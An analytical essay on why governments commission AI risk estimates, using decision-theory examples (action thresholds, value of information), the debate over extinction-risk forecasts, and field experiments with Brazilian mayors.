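# Do policymakers want AI risk estimates for decisions or for comfort?

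## What officials ask for, and four reasons they might ask

An AI risk estimate is any statement of how likely a harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is, how severe it would be or how soon it could happen, whether given as a number, a range or a judgment in words. Governments, legislatures and international bodies ask for these estimates, pay for them or require them by law. The usual explanation is that officials need them to make good decisions. Officials may also want to relieve their discomfort at not knowing, to have something to point to when critics attack a decision, or to put the decision off. The reason matters to whoever supplies the estimate, because a figure that would calm a minister may not help her decide.

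The demand for forecasts regardless of their accuracy is older than AI. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow served as a weather officer in the US Army Air Corps, in a group that forecast the number of rainy days in combat areas a month ahead. Ross Starr tells the story in his reference entry *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph*. The young statisticians in the Weather Division tested the forecasting methods against a simple baseline drawn from historical data and found that they were not significantly more reliable. They sent the general a memo suggesting that he disband the group. Six months later, his secretary replied that the general was "well aware that your forecasts are no good", but that they were "required for planning purposes", and the group stayed. Arrow gave his own account in an essay for Michael Szenberg's collection *Eminent Economists*, which Syll (2014) quotes in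 *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time*. He vouches only for the approximate wording of the reply, so the quoted words are less reliable than the outline of the story.

The general may have had a point. A staff planning a month of operations has to assume something about rain, and it helps if every branch assumes the same thing. But the historical average would have served that purpose about as well, without a forecasting group. The forecasts probably added no accuracy. They may have made the plans look scientific or given the planners someone to blame for an operation ruined by rain, or nobody may have wanted to close an office in wartime. The anecdote isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

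### What officials can order

The most direct risk estimate is a probability. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety with ten bills before it. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", while staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not put a number on the worst case (Stan, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, 2026). Estimates of timing count too. Five days earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, had told a US Senate subcommittee that he would guess there was about a 50% chance of AI companies automating their own research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, 2026).

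Many witnesses prefer words to numbers, but the words can be imprecise. Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, told a conference that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, according to the Harvard Kennedy School (2026). He added that prominent experts have little to gain from giving explicit numbers, because they risk their reputations if they are wrong. A vague answer may therefore reflect the expert's caution and be weak evidence of what the official wanted.

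Surveys collect many such judgments at once. In a university study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on probability, severity and several other scales. It used the Delphi method, which surveys experts in repeated rounds so that they can revise their answers. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which is also not an official body, asked forecasters about possible harms in May and June 2026 and, for many questions, had them assume a particular pace of AI progress. Such work reaches governments indirectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on research by the same institute and by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for its scenarios and forecasts.

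The *International AI Safety Report* is itself an evidence review. It synthesises existing research on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and what might prevent it. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit started the series. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It contains no policy recommendations. The United Nations has since set up its own 40-member scientific panel, which published a preliminary review in July 2026 and, according to the UN (2026), will publish a comprehensive one in 2027.

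Some products deliberately leave out probabilities. Officials wrote five accounts of the year 2030 for the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). In the mildest, "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks. The office treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope. It invites policy teams to consider how a plan would fare in each one, and it says its earlier set is in "regular demand" across government. Although the office is describing its own product, this suggests that officials who ask about AI risk do not always want a number. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, summarises a similar exercise co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office.

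Governments also test models directly. The primary role of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *AI safety*, a briefing for the House of Commons (Rough, 2026), is to test new models before and after release. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how well models and PhD-level experts write laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. A score on such a test measures a model's present ability under set conditions. It becomes an AI risk estimate only when somebody infers from it how likely or how bad a harm is, which requires further assumptions about who would use the model, with what equipment and against what defences.

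An official's choice among these products also limits how she can use the answer. Using scenarios without likelihoods, she can discover that a plan collapses in one future out of five, but not whether that future is likely enough to be worth insuring against. If she has only a probability, she can see how likely an outcome is estimated to be, but not which plans would fail if it happened.

### Risk and ambiguity

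Economists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of ambiguity when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people offered a prize for drawing red prefer the first urn, as though the second held fewer than 50 red balls. They also prefer the first urn when the prize is for drawing black, as though the second held fewer than 50 black balls, but an urn of 100 balls can't hold fewer than 50 of each color. These choices show ambiguity aversion, a preference for a known probability over an unknown one, other things equal.

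Estimates of AI catastrophe resemble the second urn. Lohn's brief for policymakers, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), cites a study in which a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001 and a group of worried experts put it at 0.25, a 250-fold gap. Lohn argues that this uncertainty is mostly ignorance, with randomness playing a small part, and that a single probability hides the difference. He proposes splitting an expert's judgment into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An expert at (0.25, 0.75, 0) claims to know a good deal, while one at (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) claims to know almost nothing. Yet if each has to give one number, both can answer 0.25, because in both cases the evidence for catastrophe makes up a quarter of whatever evidence there is. A minister who hears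 "25%" cannot tell which expert she is listening to. Lohn would have her also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

Sources disagree about how far research can shrink such ignorance. The Government Office for Science says that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Lohn thinks that studies of model behaviour are already turning some of the ignorance into measurable chance, though most of that work lies ahead. Lohn has the stronger case. Somebody could tip out Ellsberg's second urn and count the balls, and a test of whether a model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure does something similar for one small part of the AI question. Polling people who have never seen inside the urn can give the minister a number, but it adds no knowledge of the contents.

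### One minister, four motives

Suppose, then, that a minister asks her chief scientist for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in the next ten years.

An official may have a licensing bill on her desk that she will sign if the chance of harm is above one in a thousand and drop if it is below. An estimate of that chance then has decision value, which is how much having the estimate before she chooses is expected to improve her choice. One in a thousand is her action threshold, the probability of harm above which the measure is worth adopting.

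Or there is no bill, and she simply finds "about 3%" easier to live with than "nobody knows". That is ambiguity aversion.

Or she made up her mind about the bill last month, and she wants a figure from a respected panel to read out in parliament now and give to an inquiry later. The first use is legitimating, which means presenting a choice as justified or a body as competent. The second is blame avoidance, which means choosing what will be hard to fault later, even if another option has better expected results.

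Or an election is coming, the bill splits her party, and a panel that needs eighteen months would give her a respectable reason to postpone the choice. This is strategic delay if she doesn't expect the panel's findings to improve her choice. But if she does, and signing now would be hard to undo, waiting may be the better decision. Economists call the gain from waiting in that case option value.

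The official words her request the same way every time, but what would satisfy her depends on why she is asking. If her decision depends on a threshold, she needs an estimate good enough to tell which side of it the risk falls on. If she wants peace of mind, any figure she can believe will do. If she is preparing for an inquiry, the panel's standing matters more than its figure. If she is thinking about the election, she gets most of the benefit on the day she appoints the panel.

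A minister who asks for an estimate may already have a view of the risk. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. An official who already holds such a view and commissions another estimate may want to check it, and may also want to be able to attribute it to someone else.

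### Why the stated reason settles little

The bodies that commission and produce AI risk estimates give reasons that are nearly all about decisions. In the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), the Secretary-General presented the panel as a way to close a gap in knowledge about AI. Bengio and colleagues write that governments started their review so that institutions could act in proportion to how severe and likely the risks are.

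These statements may well be sincere, but they are weak evidence of motive because an official with any of the four motives would make them. A minister who wants cover would lose it by saying so, and one who wants to delay has good reason to stress the importance of evidence. Suppose that 90% of ministers who want help with a decision would describe their request that way, and that 80% of those who want cover would too. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely should then raise the probability that the minister wants help from 50% to about 53%. These figures are invented, but any pair of similar figures would give much the same result. Ministers also may not know their own motives well, and staff often draft the explanation. An awkward admission is stronger evidence, which is why economists still repeat the reply from Arrow's general.

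A request may also have no single motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* opens with three forewords. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs it, recalls a mandate to inform critical decisions. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, expects the shared understanding to "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, ties safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power, and hopes the findings will help countries shape national strategies. The report serves all of these purposes, so "decision aid" and "confidence-building exercise" would each accurately describe what at least one of the three wants from it.

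Members of a legislature can use the same hearing for different purposes. According to *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), the New York council called its October hearing to weigh a package of bills from its speaker, Julie Menin, and all 51 members were entitled to sit in. A member with an open mind could use Turner's "one in three" to decide how to vote. A sponsor of the bills could use it to win that member over, and a member who preferred to wait could cite the companies' inability to give any number at all. Interpreting a request for an estimate therefore requires knowing who made it and what choice, if any, that person has to make.

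"Comfort" can also mean two things. One is private relief, which a minister feels once she has a figure. Even a frightening figure can bring relief, since somebody who dislikes ambiguity may prefer a firm "one in three" to no answer. The other is public reassurance, in which citizens learn that a competent body is watching the problem. This can benefit the public as well as the official, for instance if people take up a safe and useful system that they would otherwise have avoided, but it does harm if the system is not safe. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* states that serious security risks "must be addressed to build public trust", which makes the trust depend on somebody reducing the risks and not merely estimating them.

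## When an estimate can change a choice

An estimate helps a minister decide only if some answer she might receive would change her choice. Doctors judge diagnostic tests the same way. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient.

Decision theorists can calculate how much such an answer is worth. The main measure is the gain from resolving an uncertainty completely before choosing. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* credits it to 1961 work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 article, *Information Value Theory*. The calculation requires a choice, a measure of how bad each outcome would be, and some idea of the probabilities.

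### The action threshold

The following example is invented, and its units could be billions of dollars. An AI catastrophe would cost 1,000. A minister can impose a safeguard that costs 10 and halves the chance of the catastrophe over the next ten years. If that chance is p, leaving things alone costs 1,000p on average, and imposing the safeguard costs 10 + 500p. The two amounts are equal when p is 2%, so 2% is her action threshold. In general:

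action threshold = cost of the safeguard ÷ (loss from the catastrophe × share of the risk that the safeguard removes)

If the safeguard removed only a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 10%. If instead the harm from the catastrophe were a million rather than a thousand, the threshold would be 0.002%. An AI expert can help estimate the probability, and perhaps the share of the risk removed. It is partly a political judgment how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the burden of preventing it.

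The idea comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer described it in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their formula for a doctor who does not know whether a patient has a disease. If p is the probability of disease, treating is worth p·U₁ + (1 − p)·U₂, where U₁ is the value of treating a sick patient and U₂ of treating a healthy one. Not treating is worth p·U₃ + (1 − p)·U₄, where U₃ and U₄ are the values of leaving a sick and a healthy patient untreated. Setting the two equal gives a threshold of h ÷ (h + b), where h is the harm of treating a healthy patient and b is the benefit of treating a sick one. For the minister, h is the 10 wasted on a safeguard if no catastrophe was coming, and b is the average gain of 490 if one was, which is half of 1,000, minus the safeguard's cost of 10. The threshold is 10 ÷ (10 + 490), which is again 2%.

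The treatment threshold falls when a patient is severely ill, because withholding treatment then does more harm. It also depends on how each doctor or patient weighs the harms and benefits. Two ministers who both understand the evidence and accept the same probability can therefore still disagree about the safeguard.

### What the answer would be worth

Suppose the minister thinks the ten-year probability is either 0.5% or 5%, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 2.3%, a little above her threshold. The expected cost is 21.5 if she imposes the safeguard and 23 if she doesn't, so if she has to choose today, she imposes it.

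Suppose she learns which of the two probabilities is true, but not whether the catastrophe will happen. If the probability is 5%, she imposes the safeguard as she would have anyway, so she gains nothing from learning it. If it is 0.5%, she drops the safeguard and faces an expected cost of 5 instead of 12.5, a saving of 7.5. She gives the lower probability a 0.6 chance of being the true one, so learning the truth is worth 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5.

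Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study has a 75% chance of indicating the right probability, whichever of the two that is. If it indicates 0.5%, the minister lowers her average to about 1.3% and drops the safeguard. If it indicates 5%, she raises her average to 3.5% and keeps the safeguard.

| What the minister learns | Chance of learning it | Her average probability | Cheaper choice | Expected cost |
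|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | – | 2.3% | Safeguard | 21.5 |
| The truth is 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.5% | No safeguard | 5 |
| The truth is 5% | 0.40 | 5% | Safeguard | 35 |
| The study points to 0.5% | 0.55 | 1.3% | No safeguard | 13.2 |
| The study points to 5% | 0.45 | 3.5% | Safeguard | 27.5 |

The study lowers her expected cost from 21.5 to 19.625, averaged over its two possible findings, so it is worth 1.875. It has a 0.45 probability of leading her to drop a safeguard she doesn't need, which saves 7.5, and a 0.10 probability of leading her to drop one she does need, which costs 15. The expected saving minus the expected loss is also 1.875.

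In general, let C(a, p) be the expected loss from choice a when the chance of catastrophe is p, and let z be the study's finding. E is the average over what the minister doesn't yet know, and minₐ is the minimum over the available choices.

value of perfect information = minₐ E C(a, p) − E minₐ C(a, p)

value of a study = minₐ E C(a, p) − E minₐ E( C(a, p) | z )

Neither value can be negative, because a minister who learns something can always do what she would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice, and raises it whenever the evidence might change the choice. As Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can free evidence be bad?*, someone who sees the evidence first can choose the best option for each possible finding, so on average she does at least as well as someone who must choose one option for all of them.

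Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, subtract the cost of a study from its value to get its net benefit. The minister's study is worth 1.875, so she would lose by buying it for 2, even with a catastrophe of 1,000 at stake. But if her units are billions of dollars, 1.875 is far more than an expert panel costs, so the study can be well worth buying even though it is wrong a quarter of the time.

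### How a study loses its value

If the two probabilities were 3% and 8%, with the same weights, the minister would be more uncertain in the sense that the gap between them would grow from four and a half percentage points to five. But both probabilities are above 2%, so she would impose the safeguard whichever is true, and even a perfect study would be of no use to her.

By one measure, the official learns more from the study in the second case than in the first. Jackson and colleagues distinguish decisions from estimation problems, where the aim is to get a quantity right and a study's value is how much it reduces the variance of the estimate. Learning the truth removes a variance of 4.86 squared percentage points in the first case and 6 in the second. An official who wanted an accurate number for its own sake would therefore prefer the second study, even though it cannot affect what she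 does.

The estimate would regain its value for the decision if the safeguard cost 25 instead of 10. The action threshold would then be 5%, which is also the average of 3% and 8% at these weights, so the minister would be indifferent between acting and not acting, and learning the truth would be worth 6. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, reviews several proofs that, under certain conditions, information is worth most to somebody who is indifferent between two options. The usefulness of an AI risk estimate therefore depends partly on the choice being made. The same figure may be worth a great deal to a minister considering an expensive licensing scheme and nothing to a colleague considering a cheap reporting rule.

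The minister may also lack the authority to act. If only parliament can impose the safeguard, the study has no value to her as a decision aid, though it may help parliament. If she has partial authority, the study keeps some of its value. For example, if there is a one-in-three chance that the cabinet will follow the finding, and it will otherwise impose the safeguard whatever the study finds, the study's value falls from 1.875 to 0.625.

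An estimate can also come too late to change a choice. If a policymaker must sign or reject a safeguard in June, a panel that reports in September can't help with that decision. Even when a late estimate is still usable, the harm from waiting can outweigh the benefit of extra accuracy. Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, compared two tests of a hypothetical chemical for a regulator who acts only on strong evidence. If the results arrived at once, a five-year test was worth $36.7 billion and a rougher one-year test $31.4 billion. Once they counted the harm done while the regulator waited, the five-year test was worth $23.1 billion and the one-year test $28.9 billion.

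Finally, the study may be too inaccurate to change the minister's choice. A study that picks between 0.5% and 5% and is right only 55% of the time is as worthless to her as a coin toss. Even if it points to 0.5%, her average falls only from 2.3% to about 2.1%, which is still above her threshold, so she imposes the safeguard whatever the study finds. This is reasonable, since wrongly dropping the safeguard costs her twice as much as wrongly keeping it. The study is useful only if it is right more than about 57% of the time. Above that, a study with accuracy q is worth 10.5q − 6, or 0.3 at 60% accuracy and 3.45 at 90%.

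People tend to overrate mediocre information for this reason. Bickel imagines an oil company considering a well with an expected value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Knowing the well's true value in advance would be worth almost $4 million. In Bickel's experience, both practitioners and students believe that a seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value must be worth half as much. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the survey is worth about $0.8 million by his formula, or a fifth of what knowing the true value would be worth.

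### When the minister has only a range

If the minister won't put weights on the probabilities, she can compare the whole range with her 2% threshold. The two groups of experts that Lohn cites give estimates of 0.1% and 25%, which fall on either side of it. Research that raised the bottom of the range to 5% would justify the safeguard, even if the experts still disagreed fivefold. Narrowing the range further, to 10–12%, would be a scientific achievement but would not change her decision.

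The regulator in the chemical example follows a version of this rule. She estimates a range for the risk, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If her target risk level falls inside the range, she wants more data. If the whole range is above the target, she acts, and if it is below, she doesn't. People stay exposed to the chemical while she waits for data, so the rule treats inaction as the default even though it sounds neutral.

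Jackson and colleagues give the example of a policy to cut air pollution from transport, which is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. Their model predicts that it would prevent 375, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 800. Based on that estimate, the government should not adopt the policy, but the true number could be above 500, so better data on pollution might reverse the decision. If the interval had run from 120 to 450, better data would have been very unlikely to change the decision.

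The value of a study can be a range. In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) works through a choice between two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy, where the evidence supports twelve different sets of assumptions. Across these sets and their mixtures, perfect information is worth between £84 and £514 per patient. If research must be worth £50 to go ahead, it qualifies under every set, and if it must be worth £800, it qualifies under none. At a threshold of £250, the answer depends on which assumptions the analyst picks. An analyst who used only the reference set, which gives £329, would have recommended the research without noticing that other plausible assumptions lead to the opposite recommendation.

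The safeguard example works the same way. Suppose the minister accepts 0.5% and 5% as the possible probabilities but will say only that the weight on 5% is between 0.2 and 0.6. Learning the truth is then worth between 3 and 5. She should pay 2 for it but not 6, and at a price of 4 she can't tell whether to buy. The value is 3 at both ends of her range and reaches 5 when the weight is one third, because at that weight she is undecided about the safeguard. Iskandar proves that the lowest value of perfect information is always at an extreme, but the highest may lie in between. An official who consults only the most worried and the most relaxed experts could therefore underestimate what research is worth.

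Good's theorem can fail for people who use ranges of probabilities. Bradley and Steele describe two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss decides which urn a marble comes from, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the toss, the chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1 on average. Once someone learns which urn was chosen, the chance of black could be anything from zero to one, and she will turn the bet down if she judges options by their worst case. Because she can foresee this, she would pay a small sum not to find out which urn it is. Iskandar shows that information can't have negative value under the worst-case rule if she can commit to ignoring it. A minister who has to defend each choice again after every new report may not be able to make that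 commitment.

### Are extinction estimates accurate enough?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. According to the paper, a forecaster can justify such an estimate to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases. The second is to derive the estimate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment, which makes the estimate a guess.

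The guesses differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% for extinction by AI before 2100, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%, and three quarters of them answered 1% or less. The minister can't simply insert these figures into her calculation, because it concerns a lesser catastrophe within ten years. But if her threshold for some measure were 2%, she would adopt it if she relied on the experts' median and reject it if she relied on the superforecasters'.

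Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if they had to trust anyone, because earlier research found that trained forecasters do better than subject experts. That advantage may be small. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin for the American think tank IFP, re-examined a well-known claim that amateur forecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by about 30%. When both groups' answers were combined using the same method, the gap was 10% and not statistically significant.

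Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle the matter either. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives an answer below 1%. She would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but showing from her scores that she is worse than a perfect forecaster would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

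This is a strong argument, but how much it matters depends on the action threshold. Suppose this forecaster advises the minister. When the true risk is 0.5%, the forecaster says 1%, which is still below the safeguard's 2% threshold, so the minister correctly leaves the safeguard alone and the exaggeration does no harm. It would do harm if the threshold for a measure were 0.8%, because the minister would then adopt the measure when the risk didn't justify it. With losses as large as extinction, thresholds for cheap measures can easily be that low, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point applies to many, but not all, of the decisions they have in mind.

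Evidence about question wording is more damaging, at least for polls of the public. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a survey in which college graades gave a median chance of 2% for extinction by AI when they answered in percentages. When the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for a "1-in-X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million. A minister whose threshold for acting lay between those figures could get either decision by choosing how to phrase the question. Experts may be less swayed by wording, but this survey can't show whether they are.

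In the safeguard example, Narayanan and Kapoor are in effect claiming either that the study's accuracy is close to 50% or that nobody can know what it is. Only the first claim would make the study worthless. Suppose the minister thinks it equally likely that the panel is right 75% of the time and that it is no better than a coin flip. Its average accuracy is then 62.5%, and it is worth about 0.56. She could be 70% sure that the panel was useless and still gain slightly from listening to it. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government restricting people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a hunch isn't one. The calculation doesn't address this objection, which is about whether a decision is legitimate rather than whether it is likely to be correct.

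Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, argued in a published reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. She said Narayanan and Kapoor do this themselves when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader made a similar complaint in a comment under their essay. The critics are right on this point, because a minister who leaves the safeguard out is acting as though the chance is below 2%, even if she never names a figure.

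Hickman also values forecasts for how they change. She imagines one person who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. After an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day, the first raises the estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. These updates show how each person thinks, but neither would affect the minister's safeguard, since the first person stays below 2% and the second stays above it. The first person's numbers are also inconsistent. That person gives the attack a 1% chance, so the starting estimate should have been at least 1% of one in a thousand, or one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times the figure Hickman uses. If a professional can make this mistake in an illustration, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that officials will struggle with very small probabilities.

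Her real example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, is better. Metaculus users put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. A government that would evacuate its embassy staff at 30% had more than two months' notice, while one that would wait for 50% had about two weeks. IFP is less impressed, noting that US intelligence was describing the risk as "very high" while Metaculus was still below 50%, and that on 18 February forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv. Either way, forecasters can't build a track record on extinction as they can on invasions.

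Hickman suggests watching who is right about AI in the short run. Forecasters who keep predicting its progress correctly probably understand something about it, and she thinks much of the value for policymakers comes from spotting the precursors of a catastrophe rather than knowing its exact probability. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects because a track record on those questions is evidence of skill at them, but they doubt that a milestone such as an exam score reveals much about what AI will do in the world.

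The strength of the link between milestones and catastrophe is still disputed. Suppose a milestone arrives early in 60% of worlds where the minister's true probability of catastrophe is 5%, and in 40% of worlds where it is 0.5%. Even a perfect forecast of the milestone would then indicate the level of risk correctly only 60% of the time, and would be worth 0.3. A forecast that is right 95% of the time would be worth about 0.2, so better forecasters could add only 0.1. If a different milestone matched the level of risk 80% of the time, a perfect forecast of it would be worth 2.4. Research into which warning signs matter would therefore be worth much more to the minister than greater skill at predicting the ones she has.

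Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Such measures have thresholds close to zero, often because they bring other benefits, so no estimate of extinction risk can change the case for them. The reader who commented on their essay asked whether governments shouldn't also want policies that help if the risk is high. Some of those would be expensive. If a measure cost the minister 100 and halved the risk, its threshold would be 20%, and most experts in even the more worried half of the tournament gave lower figures. Even estimates this uncertain can rule a measure in or out when its threshold lies outside the range of serious opinion. When the threshold lies inside that range, the minister needs a reason, which the tournament doesn't provide, to believe one group of forecasters over another.

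## Evidence that officials want and use information to decide

If officials want estimates to help them choose better, they should be willing to give something up for information, prefer strong evidence to weak, change their minds when it surprises them, and sometimes act differently afterwards. In two experiments, Brazilian local leaders did all of this to some degree. US intelligence agencies, by contrast, spent a decade developing accurate crowd forecasts and then hardly used them. Part of the difference is probably that the Brazilians learned what a policy would do, while the American forecasts gave the chance that some event would happen.

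### Mayors bidding for research

For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, which holds large conferences for local leaders. Brazilian mayors suit such a study well because voters elect them directly, they have wide control over local policy, and there are more than 5,000 of them.

In the first experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, about half of them mayors, read about early childhood programmes and guessed how much one would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid to see the result of a real study. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and named the most tickets she would give up for the result. A computer then drew a number at random. If it was no higher than her bid, she gave up that number of tickets and saw the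 result. Her best strategy was to bid honestly, because her bid affected whether she got the result but not how many tickets she gave up for it.

The average bid was 45 tickets, and 99% of officials bid something. The economists let some officials trade tickets for gift cards and used those trades to estimate that 45 tickets were worth about $36, though they advise caution about the conversion. The studies on offer came from Jamaica (130 participants), Michigan (123), Colombia (1,420) and the whole United States (4,667). Officials bid about 9% more for the two large studies than for the two small ones. They did not bid more for the studies from Colombia and Jamaica, even though those countries are closer to Brazil in income.

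Officials who saw a study's result gave it about a third of the weight and their earlier guess about two thirds. Somebody who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then saw a study that found 0.1 would typically move to about 0.3. Responses varied a lot, however, as 28% of participants did not change their estimate, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% moved past it. Some of this may be rounding, since the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

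Several of these results fit decision value better than the other motives. Most of the officials changed their minds, which, as Hjort and colleagues point out, they had no need to do if they wanted research only to persuade other people. On average, participants also took bad news about as seriously as good, whereas officials looking for support for a settled view would have dismissed unwelcome results. Those whose municipalities had already run an early childhood programme, and who presumably had more use for the answer, also bid more. This last pattern is weak evidence because it is one of three the economists found when they checked 20 characteristics.

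Officials favoured large samples much less than they should have. Suppose an official's uncertainty about a programme has variance V, and a study of n people has error variance s²/n. The best weight w to put on the study is V ÷ (V + s²/n), so w ÷ (1 − w) is proportional to n. The Colombian study was 10.9 times the size of the Jamaican one, so this ratio should have been 10.9 times as large for Colombia, but it was only 1.8 times as large. For the national US study, it should have been 37.9 times as large as for the Michigan one, but it was 5.4 times as large.

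The bids varied even less with study size. Officials bid only 9% more to see large studies than small ones, but gave the large ones 53% more weight after reading them. Hjort and colleagues suggest that the bids may partly reflect confusion or a wish to please the researchers. Some officials may also have wanted an answer regardless of the study's quality, which is closer to seeking comfort than to seeking help with a decision.

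### From beliefs to policy

The first experiment used lottery tickets rather than public money and recorded officials' changes of mind on a tablet, so it could not show whether they would act on what they learned. The second experiment therefore looked at what municipalities did. At a conference in late 2016, the economists invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained what such letters contain and what research had found about their effects, including a main estimate that they raise compliance by 12%. The mayors took home a short printed brief.

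About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned each municipality's mayor and chief tax official without knowing which group the municipality was in. In the group that received no invitation, 32% of municipalities were sending reminders. Attending the session raised a municipality's likelihood of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

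Mayors who choose to attend a session on research may differ from those who don't, so the economists compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. The gap was about four points, which the economists scaled up to ten to allow for the invited mayors who didn't attend. The 10-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Tax officials reported about the same increase as mayors did, so the mayors were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

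The presentation also changed beliefs. When interviewers asked how much reminders would raise compliance locally, the uninvited group's answers were on average 7 points away from the 12% in the presentation. A mayor's attendance reduced that gap by about a fifth. Tax officials' answers improved along with the mayors', so some mayors must have passed the information on. J-PAL's *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil*, a summary from a network that promotes randomised trials, concludes that access to research may be a limiting factor in whether governments adopt effective policies, which seems right for tax reminders.

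Evidence about AI catastrophe is harder to act on than evidence about reminder letters. A letter costs little, offends few people and brings in revenue that the mayor can see within a year. It is worth sending even if it works only slightly, so the mayor needs to know only that letters work, not how well. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without any evidence might have had the same effect on mayors. A minister with an AI licensing bill faces organised opponents and a real cost, and if the law prevents a catastrophe, she will never see that it did. The mayors in Brazil also heard one trusted presenter describe studies that broadly agreed, so the experiments can't show how officials behave when they must choose between experts whose estimates differ 250-fold.

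The mayors in Hjort and colleagues' experiments hadn't commissioned any evidence. Studies of reminders were already public, yet two thirds of municipalities were not using reminders, and Hjort and colleagues ask what had stopped leaders from finding this research. The experiments show that leaders will use evidence that a respected organisation presents to them, but not why a minister who already receives plenty of evidence orders more.

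### Accurate forecasts that analysts ignored

In the American case, the government did pay for forecasts. In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, helped launch a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. Participants traded points on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a given date, and the price served as an estimate of the probability. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also ran a competition to find the best way to combine forecasts from people who state a probability directly. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, the source of the term "superforecaster", won.

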